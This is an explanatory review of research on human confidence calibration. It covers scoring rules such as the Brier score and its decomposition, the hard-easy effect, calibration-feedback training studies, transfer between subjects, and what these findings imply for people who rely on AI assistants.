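# Can AI assistants improve the calibration of their human users?

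## What it means for a person to be well calibrated

People are well calibrated when their confidence in their judgments matches how often those judgments are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Meteorologists had taken up the idea by 1906, when Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, urged forecasters to attach a number to every prediction. By the time Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the research in *Calibration of Probabilities*, psychologists had tested people's calibration on trivia questions, stock charts, handwriting samples and college exams.

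Calibration matters in a new way to people who work with AI assistants, because they must keep deciding whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, formalize this choice. On each question, the person picks either their own answer or the AI's, and scores 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best policy is to pick the answer more likely to be right, but people can misjudge their own chance of being right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, note that overconfident users may dismiss correct advice, while underconfident users may accept bad advice. They think this is a key reason showing users the AI's confidence has had mixed results. Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

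Whether an AI assistant could make its users better at judging their own chances of being right depends on what "better" means. A user's general level of confidence might become more sensible, or the user might get better at sensing which particular judgments are likely to be wrong. Either improvement can happen without the other, and some popular scores do not separate them.

### The vocabulary

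Calibration is a property of a set of judgments. One wrong answer given with 70% confidence doesn't show that a person is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated person gets about three in ten such answers wrong. To measure calibration, researchers collect many judgments, group them by stated confidence, and calculate the share that was right in each group. Plotting those shares against stated confidence gives a calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated person, the curve is the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

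Overconfidence means that average confidence is higher than the share of judgments that are right. It is the usual finding in untrained people, whose 90% answers are right only about 75% of the time according to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). Over-extremity is a close relative: giving probabilities nearer to 0 or 100% than one's knowledge warrants. The difference shows up when people state the chance of an event and do not pick an answer first. Suppose someone says 95% for half of a set of medical images and 5% for the rest, and the disease is present in 75% and 25% of them. The average stated probability is 50%, which is exactly right, yet every single judgment is too extreme. (Some researchers measure this by the slope of a fitted calibration curve.)

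Discrimination is how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, or how well probabilities separate events from non-events. Researchers also call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity. Metacognition is the wider ability to judge and control one's own thinking. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat the trial-by-trial link between confidence and accuracy as a way to measure it. Self-monitoring, one part of metacognition, is noticing how well one is doing.

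### Scoring a set of judgments

The oldest score still in wide use is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the probability stated for judgment i, and oᵢ is 1 if the judgment was right (or the event occurred) and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

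In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this number into three parts. Sort the judgments into groups that share the same stated probability. Let nₖ be the number of judgments in group k, pₖ the probability stated there, aₖ the share that turned out right, and a the share right overall. Then:

Brier score = a(1 − a) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)² + (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − aₖ)²

The Brier score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error. To calculate the last two, we group a person's judgments by the probability they stated. Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual hit rate in each group, averaged over the groups. Discrimination is large when some groups have a much higher hit rate than others, whatever probabilities the person assigned to them.

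The meaning of the uncertainty term depends on how the experimenter asks the question. If people first pick an answer (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and then state their confidence in it, a is the share of answers they got right, so Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the term "knowledge". If people state the chance that an event occurs, a is the frequency of the event, which they cannot change, and the discrimination term reflects their knowledge instead. So a trainee who learns to recognise cancerous cells will raise their discrimination score on the second kind of test without gaining insight into their own mistakes.

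A second measure of discrimination, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't use squares. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carried higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is undefined for anyone who gets everything right or everything wrong. On the six-question test in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI help, this ruled out 64 of the 146 people in the group that had no AI.

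Much of the AI literature uses expected calibration error instead of Murphy's squared term:

Expected calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ |aₖ − pₖ|

Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. Computer scientists developed it for models, and Ma and colleagues apply it to people. Because it ignores the direction of the gap, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, separately report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The result also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins plus one for absolute certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment with novices judging blood cells, uses five bins for its Murphy scores and computes everything twice, because people like round numbers, which can fall on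 the border between two bins.

All of these scores need a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagined an assessor who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. Their preliminary simulations suggested that she could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test up to half the time.

### A worked example

A person answers 100 questions. She says she is 90% confident in 50 of her answers, and 35 of those are right. She says she is 60% confident in the other 50, and 30 of those are right. Her 60% answers are perfectly calibrated, but her 90% answers are right only 70% of the time.

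Overall she is right 65% of the time, so uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Calibration error comes entirely from the 90% answers, which make up half the test and where her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 0.2, so it is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Her accuracy on each half of the test is five points from the overall 65%, so discrimination is 0.05² = 0.0025. The Brier score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error, or 0.2275 − 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.245. Expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

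If she replaced every "90%" with "70%" and changed nothing else, her calibration error would drop to zero, which is perfect calibration by the usual standards, and her Brier score would fall to 0.225. But she would have no better idea than before which of her answers are wrong, because the same 15 mistakes would be among her more confident answers and the same 20 among her less confident ones.

This is a general rescaling, which changes a person's overall level of confidence without changing how the items rank. The alternative is item-level learning, in which a person learns which items deserve doubt. The table compares the two and includes a person who says 65% for every item. In all four rows, 65 out of 100 answers are right.

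| | Stated confidence and results | Calibration error | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% on 50 (35 right); 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| General rescaling | 70% on 50 (35 right); 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| One figure for everything | 65% on 100 (65 right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
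| Item-level learning | 80% on 50 (40 right); 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.66 | 0.205 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues warned anyone planning to train people about the case in the third row. A trainee who gives the overall hit rate as their confidence in every answer has excellent calibration but conveys no information about any particular item. Our rescaled person does only slightly better.

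This difference affects how well a person can use an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant is right 76% of the time on both halves of the test, and the user knows this and goes with whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. Before the rescaling, she keeps her own answers on the "90%" items and takes the assistant's on the others, for an expected 35 + 38 = 73 right answers. After the rescaling, she takes the assistant's answer on every item and gets 76. With item-level learning, she keeps the 50 answers she is good at and takes the assistant's on the rest, for 40 + 38 = 78, which is more than she or the assistant would get alone.

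In this case, rescaling keeps the user from making the results worse, while item-level learning lets her improve them. With a weaker assistant that is right 66% of the time, rescaling would not change any of her decisions. She would get 68% right with or without it, and 73% with item-level learning.

Rescaling is also much easier than improving discrimination. Li and Steyvers note that engineers can often repair an AI model's calibration after training by applying a simple formula to its outputs, whereas better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. Something similar seems likely for people, since anyone can follow the instruction "be less sure" without learning anything about the questions.

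Accuracy can't show whether a person has learned to sort the items better or has only shrunk every judgment towards 50%, because a person can learn which items are hard without changing any answer. Discrimination scores help, but they reduce a whole pattern of judgments to one number. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* adds a further check. It fits a curve that converts each person's stated probabilities into observed frequencies, once for the judgments before training and once for those after. If the person has only shrunk every judgment, the conversion undoes the shrinking and the two sets of converted judgments look the same. If the later set is more spread out, the person must have learned to sort the items better.

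### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect, makes it difficult to summarize a person's calibration in a single figure.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people adjusted their confidence too little for the difficulty of a test. Across 16 of their own experiments and sub-experiments with two-option questions, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people did notice that some tests were harder. The calibration curves were essentially the same when the researchers gave a purely hard test to 48 new people and a purely easy one to 45 others, so the pattern did not come from selecting hard and easy items after the event.

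Two further results from that review suggest that much of what looks like self-knowledge comes from knowing how to answer the questions. In one, people studied ten handwriting samples, then judged whether a European or an American had written others. People who studied labeled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than people who studied unlabeled ones, who got 51% right. Nobody had taught either group anything about confidence. In the other, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. They got 76% right on both, and their calibration was no better in their own field.

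Why does the effect occur? One tempting answer is vanity, but a simpler explanation needs no bias at all. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, model a person who has just taken a quiz and does not yet know the score. She has a prior expectation m, formed before seeing the questions, and a gut feeling y about how it went, which is right on average but noisy. A sensible estimate mixes them:

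expected score = αm + (1 − α)y

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise in the gut feeling. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10 and the weights are equal. If the quiz was easy and her gut feeling is 9, she estimates 7. If it was hard and her gut feeling is 1, she estimates 3. On average she underestimates her score on easy quizzes and overestimates it on hard ones, even though she has reasoned correctly.

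Language models make the same kind of error. Michael and colleagues asked eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Only the difficulty changed between those questions, so the result is consistent with confidence responding too weakly to difficulty.

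A calibration score depends on both the person and the test. A course that lowers everyone's confidence by ten points could look like a success on a hard test and a failure on an easy one. The choice of questions also matters. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention questions that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and nobody could be well calibrated on a short test full of those.

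### Confidence in what?

Studies of AI users also differ in what kind of confidence they measure. Three kinds are common, often under the same name.

One is confidence in single answers, which the formulas above require. Only this one of the three can show whether someone knows which of their own answers to doubt. Ma and colleagues propose a simple version for individual cases. A judgment is matched if it is confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and otherwise it is mismatched. This method is easy to apply, but it should not be used as a substitute for calibration. If 70% counts as confident, a person who says 70% and is right exactly 70% of the time will still be mismatched on three of every ten answers.

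Another is the estimate of one's total score. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (2026), a review, accepts both this and item-by-item confidence as ways of measuring calibration, and for some purposes that is fine. But the two can disagree. People who are too sure of their answers one at a time may still give an accurate count of how many they got right, or even a count that is too low. Moore and Healy add that being too sure of a single answer mixes up two errors, overestimating one's performance and being too certain of what one believes. A total-score estimate can pull them apart, since a student may be far too certain that she has failed an exam she in fact passed. (They also distinguish overplacement, the mistaken belief that one is better than other people, which tends to be strongest on easy tasks, where people underestimate their own scores.)

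A person's estimate of their total score doesn't show discrimination, the ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone can correctly predict a score of 13 out of 20 without knowing which seven answers were wrong. *Designing Against Deskilling* measures both score estimation and discrimination in the same people, which is the better practice. In the group without AI, people underestimated their score by an average of 0.93 questions out of six. Their discrimination, measured by AUC, averaged 0.75 among those for whom it could be calculated.

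Knowing how far to trust an AI's answers is different from knowing how far to trust your own. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI. This count can't separate people's beliefs about the AI from their beliefs about themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident, one that was underconfident, and even one whose high confidence signalled low accuracy. A person could do this perfectly and still be a poor judge of their own unaided answers. It is sounder to ask people about their confidence in the AI and in themselves separately, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) did. It found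 that receiving advice raised both.

### With the AI and without it

The last distinction is whether calibration is measured while the person has an AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and the researchers compared how well people thought they had done with how well they did. Because the person and the AI produced that performance together, a user could estimate it well by knowing a lot about the AI.

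To test whether people keep anything they learned about calibration once the AI is gone, a study needs a different design, with a final stage in which they work unaided. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, stating their confidence throughout. The 300 novices in the blood-cell experiment likewise judged images without the AI, then with its predictions shown after each judgment, then without it again.

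A user may be well calibrated with an assistant but poorly calibrated without it. Suppose someone is right 85% of the time with an assistant and reports 85% confidence, so she is well calibrated on average. Without the assistant, her accuracy falls to 65%. In effect the questions have become harder, and the hard-easy effect suggests that her confidence will fall by less than her accuracy. She will then look overconfident even if using the AI didn't change her self-knowledge. So the informative comparison is between her unaided judgments before and after using the AI, on questions of similar difficulty. The blood-cell experiment came close to this by drawing the images for every stage from the same mix of easy and hard cases.

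## Training people by scoring their confidence

People can train their calibration without any AI. A trainee answers a question, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph, and states the probability that the answer is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. After a hundred or more answers, a trainer groups them by stated confidence and works out the percentage of right answers in each group. The trainee sees where the stated probabilities were too high or too low and adjusts in the next round. This is called calibration feedback, or performance feedback in some papers.

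Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, explained the idea to participants with two invented people, Paul and Baruch. Each answered 100 questions and got 72 right.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Paul: share right | Baruch: share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 20 | 75% | 65% |
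| 90% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 20 | 100% | 80% |

Paul is perfectly calibrated. Baruch is too sure when he says 100% and not sure enough when he says 50%. His errors cancel out, so his average confidence is 72%, the same as his hit rate, and a trainer who reported only his average overconfidence would find nothing to correct. From the full table, he can learn to say 60% when he feels like saying 50%, and 80% when he feels certain. If he replaced each confidence level with the hit rate beside it, his calibration error would fall from 0.018 to zero, but his discrimination would stay at 0.011, well below Paul's 0.035.

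Some of Baruch's rows could reflect luck, though. He got eight of his ten 60% answers right, but a perfectly calibrated person would get at least eight right about one time in six. The procedure takes so many judgments to reduce the effect of luck.

### Why single outcomes teach so little

Outcome feedback means telling people after each judgment whether it was right. It contains the information they need, but it is very hard to use because people can learn almost nothing about their calibration from a single right or wrong answer.

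Someone who says she is 80% sure when she should say 65% would need about 30 answers at the 80% level to be reasonably sure she was overconfident. If she uses five or six different levels, she would need 150 to 200 answers in all. Without calibration feedback, she would also have to remember how confident she said she was in each answer and whether it was right.

In theory, outcome feedback could be enough. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue that people who know the outcomes of all previous events when they make each judgment always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, they expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a person bases ten answers on the same half-remembered rule, which she thinks has a 70% chance of being correct. She can sensibly give 70% for every answer, but she will get either all ten right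 or all ten wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train calibration "may be misplaced", although they doubt that this problem invalidates the earlier findings of overconfidence. The problem should matter less on a long test of unrelated trivia questions.

Experiments with outcome feedback have had mixed results. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compares two of them. In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In 1997, Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test raised overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that the effect depends on whether the feedback gives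 people an accurate idea of how well they are doing overall.

Simple outcome feedback sometimes improves calibration. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) tested three kinds of feedback on people forecasting stock prices, including outcome feedback, and calibration improved with all three. But outcome feedback leaves people to work out the pattern in their errors themselves, and they may get it wrong.

### Eleven sessions or one

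*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is perhaps the most intensive study of calibration feedback. Trainees answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they spent five to ten minutes with a trainer discussing their personal calibration graph and several scores, including the Brier score and a measure of overconfidence. The researchers never told trainees the correct answers, as they explain in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), so nobody could improve by learning the facts.

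The trainees learned a good deal, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The remaining ten sessions, with 2,000 more judgments per person, added very little. A second experiment with only three training sessions produced the same pattern. The researchers trained 24 people across the two experiments.

The trainees improved in a single jump, which suggests that they learned one simple correction, such as "when I feel certain, say 85%". If they had learned to notice subtle signs that an answer was wrong, we would expect them to improve gradually with practice.

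The benefit spread modestly to several related tasks in which people judged probabilities, but not to two others. A simple correction could produce this pattern, because it helps only where a person's confidence is wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wondered whether their unusually long instructions partly explained this, and tested the idea in the 1981 experiment with Paul and Baruch. They recruited 71 people through a student newspaper and gave them the first 200 questions from the training study. About half received short instructions. The rest received three typed pages that explained calibration and included the two invented records, which the experimenter went through in detail.

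The long instructions made no significant difference to confidence, calibration or anything else the researchers measured. Both groups were overconfident by about ten points, and only 6 of the 71 people had a calibration error below 0.010, the researchers' limit for "pretty well calibrated". Understanding calibration is evidently not enough to achieve it, and people seem to need to see their own results. But the experiment also suggests that some of the original trainees, whom the researchers had recruited through personal contacts, were unusual, which is a reason for caution about that study of 24 people.

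### Calibration feedback and lessons in the subject

None of this shows that trainees got better at discrimination, or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Stone and Opel report that calibration feedback had no effect on discrimination in the 1980 study. They describe a similar result from *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992). Participants in that study made 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three.

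Calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but left discrimination unchanged. Another group, given feedback on its discrimination scores, did not improve on any measure. This may be because a low discrimination score shows a forecaster that she is failing to separate likely winners from likely losers, but not what to look for.

Stone and Opel then compared calibration feedback with lessons in the subject itself. They recruited 84 psychology students who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks. For each slide, the students stated the probability that the work came from the later of two given periods. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, according to a test on 50 other students.

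The researchers then split the students into three groups for 45 minutes. In one group, 29 students each saw their own calibration graph and received two to five minutes of individual advice, especially about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another 30 attended a half-hour lecture on the features of each period, then took a practice quiz. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task instead of training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

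| | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Hard slides: discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Hard slides: right answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
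| Easy slides: discrimination | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Easy slides: right answers | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while the lecture improved only discrimination and made overconfidence much worse on the easy slides. The differences from the untrained group were clearest on the hard slides. On the easy slides, the untrained students also became somewhat less overconfident and better at discriminating, and neither kind of training helped significantly more than no training.

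Brier scores on the hard slides improved in both trained groups, for different reasons. Overconfidence did so much harm that, before training, every group scored worse than the 0.25 a student would get by saying 50% every time. Calibration feedback removed most of this deficit without teaching students about art, but only the students who attended the lecture ended up below 0.25.

The lecture raised overconfidence because the students did not know how much it had helped them. On the hard slides, their average confidence rose by about 15 points and their accuracy by 14. On the easy slides, their confidence rose by about 14 points but their accuracy by only 7. Stone and Opel consider this a reasonable mistake, since the students knew they had learned something but could not check how much. The lecturer had also presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, which may have made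 students expect nearly perfect scores.

In the handwriting experiment, by contrast, people who studied labeled samples became both more accurate and better calibrated. Stone and Opel note that participants had to work out the rules for themselves, so they may have expected less of what they learned. The hard-easy effect could also explain the result, because people were close to guessing before they studied the samples and found the test only moderately difficult afterward.

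Calibration and discrimination need different training because they depend on different information. A student can learn from a calibration graph that only three quarters of her "100%" answers are right, but not which ones are wrong. A lecture on medieval sculpture can help her recognise it, but she won't learn from the lecture how often she will still make mistakes. Stone and Opel recommend that training programs include both kinds of training.

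One earlier study seems to contradict this. In 1988, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found that personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the feedback led people to spread their answers over more confidence levels, which can raise a discrimination score even when people have learned nothing.

### A push towards lower confidence

On the easy slides, Stone and Opel's calibration feedback turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) found a larger problem of this kind among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took Calibrated Probability Assessments, a commercial online course that normally lasts three to four hours.

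The course includes six calibration tests with feedback and teaches two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", trainees imagine a choice between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. They lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer, until they have no preference. In the "premortem", they assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise their estimate.

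The analysts took a test on the populations of large cities about a week before the course and again after it, usually within a few days. They judged 20 statements as true or false (for example, that New York had a larger population than Tokyo in 2020) and gave their confidence in each answer. For 20 other questions, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population. People are overconfident on this second task if fewer than 90% of their ranges contain the right figure.

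Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about their true-or-false answers. Afterwards, they were less confident on both tasks, so their overconfidence about the ranges fell by 1.17 standard deviations, but their underconfidence about the true-or-false answers grew by 0.37.

Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the true-or-false answers. Averaging the two would also have been misleading. The average bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1, but only because overconfidence on one task now cancelled out underconfidence on the other.

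Kelly and Mandel think the course mostly taught the analysts to be less confident and did not improve their self-monitoring. Someone with better self-monitoring should become more confident where she was underconfident. They also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06), even though both tasks were about city populations. This argument is weaker because 20 questions per task give a noisy measure of each person's improvement, and noise brings correlations closer to zero.

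The experiment had no untrained comparison group, but changes that would have happened without training probably don't explain why the analysts' confidence shifted in the same direction on two tasks where they had started with opposite biases. The experiment's measures compared only average confidence with average accuracy, so they can't rule out that the analysts also became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

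The course itself may be part of the cause. It warned trainees that they were probably overconfident, told them to start with extremely wide ranges, and used a scale with two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. In the premortem, trainees look for reasons to doubt an answer but never for reasons to trust it. A more balanced course might do better, and Kelly and Mandel recommend that organizations find out whether their staff are overconfident or underconfident before buying one. This matters in practice because an underconfident report gives decision-makers less information than the analyst has.

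### Replacing the trainer with software

Individual sessions with a trainer are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the feedback, as an AI coach would have to do. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, people forecast the results of baseball games. In the second, they estimated the chance that competitors in a modified game of blackjack would go bust by exceeding the permitted total. In each experiment, some people received automated feedback on their own forecasts and a control group received no training.

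The feedback made people less confident than the control group. In the blackjack experiment, this reduced overconfidence and improved calibration overall, but the gain was less clear for baseball. This is a more modest achievement than better self-knowledge, and Stone and colleagues accordingly say that the software can lower the confidence of people who start out overconfident.

Another approach is to score people after every answer. With a "proper" scoring rule, people get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. Two examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argued that a rule for training needs qualities besides being proper. The Practical scoring rule is a version of the logarithmic rule that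 is meant to be more intuitive for learners.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested the Practical scoring rule in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. A third group also received a Practical score after each answer and a report after each block on whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others.

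A score after every answer has much the same weakness as outcome feedback. Under the ordinary logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms), the person who says 80% when she should say 65% gets −0.22 for each right answer and −1.61 for each wrong one. Saying 65% instead would improve her average score by only 0.06 per answer, while luck moves her score on any one answer by about 0.66 either way. These swings would make the small effect of her overconfidence hard to notice.

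That doesn't explain why the reports after each block failed too. These showed people whether they were over- or underconfident overall, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also showed trainees their hit rate at each confidence level and talked through the results with them. Martin and Mandel note that the successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced trainers. The questions may also have mattered. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on similar comparisons of cities, so there may have been little overconfidence for feedback to remove. The result comes from far more people than the older training studies had, and it is hard to square with the assumption that any accurate feedback on confidence will work.

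### From a feeling to a number

In the 1981 experiment, participants given the long instructions were asked to examine their "gut feelings" of certainty and translate them into a probability. A person could improve at this task by developing feelings that track the truth more closely or by attaching better numbers to the same feelings. The evidence suggests that calibration feedback mostly improves the numbers.

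Stone and Opel's students show this most directly. The students who had attended the lecture and those who had received no training both still used 0% and 100% more than any other answers, and these were generally their worst calibrated. The students who had received calibration feedback rarely used them, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%. But at any given confidence level, their hit rates were only slightly closer to perfect calibration than those of the other groups. Most of their improvement came from avoiding the worst-calibrated answers, as the trainer had told them to.

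In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suspected the same of other methods for reducing overconfidence. Few had worked, and those that had may only have suggested to people how to change their numbers, without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

Misunderstanding percentages doesn't fully explain overconfidence. In the 1981 experiment, people were wrong on about one in six of the answers they called certain, and everyone knows what it means to be certain. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that overconfidence comes more from how people think about their knowledge than from the unfamiliar scale. But training can help people correct for feeling too confident without changing the feeling, much as someone can allow for a clock that is ten minutes fast. The correction works as long as the error stays the same, but a person's confidence can be too high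 on hard questions and too low on easy ones. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees returned for a later test, they were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

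## Whether the training carries over to other subjects

Trainers often use general-knowledge questions, because anyone can answer them and the answers are easy to check. But few people need to be well calibrated about trivia, so the training is more useful if it also improves people's judgments on tasks and subjects they did not practice, an effect psychologists call transfer.

### A habit or a set of cues

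A trainee could carry two things over to a new subject. One is a habit of giving less extreme numbers. Someone who has learned to say 80% when she feels certain can do so on any question, even in a subject she doesn't know. The other is knowledge of the cues that signal a mistake. An art student may have noticed that she often confuses two particular periods, but this won't help her predict football results.

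The habit should help in a new subject if a person's overconfidence there is more than half as large as the correction. If she is overconfident by g and the habit lowers her confidence by d, the squared gap between her confidence and her accuracy changes from g² to (g − d)², which is smaller when g > d/2. The table shows this for the trainee who says 80% instead of 100%.

| Share of her "certain" answers that are right | Squared gap if she says 100% | Squared gap if she says 80% |
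|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |

The habit makes her calibration worse in a subject where 95% of the answers she is certain of are right. Like any general rescaling of confidence, it doesn't change her discrimination, which is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

The two explanations therefore predict different results. If people learn a habit, their confidence should fall in every subject, their calibration should improve only where they are clearly overconfident, and their discrimination should stay the same. If they learn cues, their discrimination should improve, but only in subjects where the same cues apply. Some cues, such as hesitation, might signal mistakes in many subjects, so a person who learned to notice them could benefit in subjects the training didn't cover.

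### From general knowledge to eyewitness memory

Adams and Adams (1961) trained people on a series of tasks and then tested them on a separate one. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) reports that the trainees' calibration improved on the new task, but less than on the practiced tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees also improved on some new tasks but not on others. Smaller gains on new tasks fit both explanations, so researchers need to measure discrimination separately to tell the explanations apart.

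*I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) examined whether a witness's answers to general-knowledge questions could show how far to trust the witness's confidence about an event. In the first experiment, which involved no training, 117 students answered 46 general-knowledge questions and, two to seven days later, 46 questions about two people who had spoken to their class, such as what color shirt a speaker wore. The students were overconfident by 16 points on general knowledge and by 19 points on what they had seen.

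Students who were more overconfident on one test tended to be more overconfident on the other (a correlation of 0.34), although their accuracy on the two tests was almost unrelated (0.09). Confidence is therefore partly a personal habit that people bring to different subjects, so training that changes the habit may help in more than one subject. But overconfidence on one test explains only about 12% of the variation in overconfidence on the other, so a correction that suits someone on general knowledge will often be too large or too small in other subjects.

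In the second experiment, 96 students watched a film clip of about three minutes and answered 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later they answered 50 questions about the clip. On the first page of the second test, a third of the students read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. Another third read only that most people tend to be overconfident. The rest read no warning.

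The warnings lowered average confidence about the clip from 69% to 56%, and overconfidence from 17 points to 6. The personal warning may have worked slightly better than the general one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither warning improved discrimination, which is what we would expect if students had learned a habit. They could hardly have learned anything else from the general warning, since it contained no information about their own mistakes.

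More surprisingly, the students' calibration scores did not improve either. If the warnings had lowered confidence equally on every answer, calibration error should have fallen by about 0.025 (0.17² − 0.06²). The scores varied too much between students for an experiment of this size to detect such a change reliably. Each student also gave only about three answers at each of the scale's 16 confidence levels, so the percentages correct used to calculate the calibration score were mostly luck. The experiment shows that a warning can reduce overconfidence in a new subject, but it is weak evidence that calibration stayed the same.

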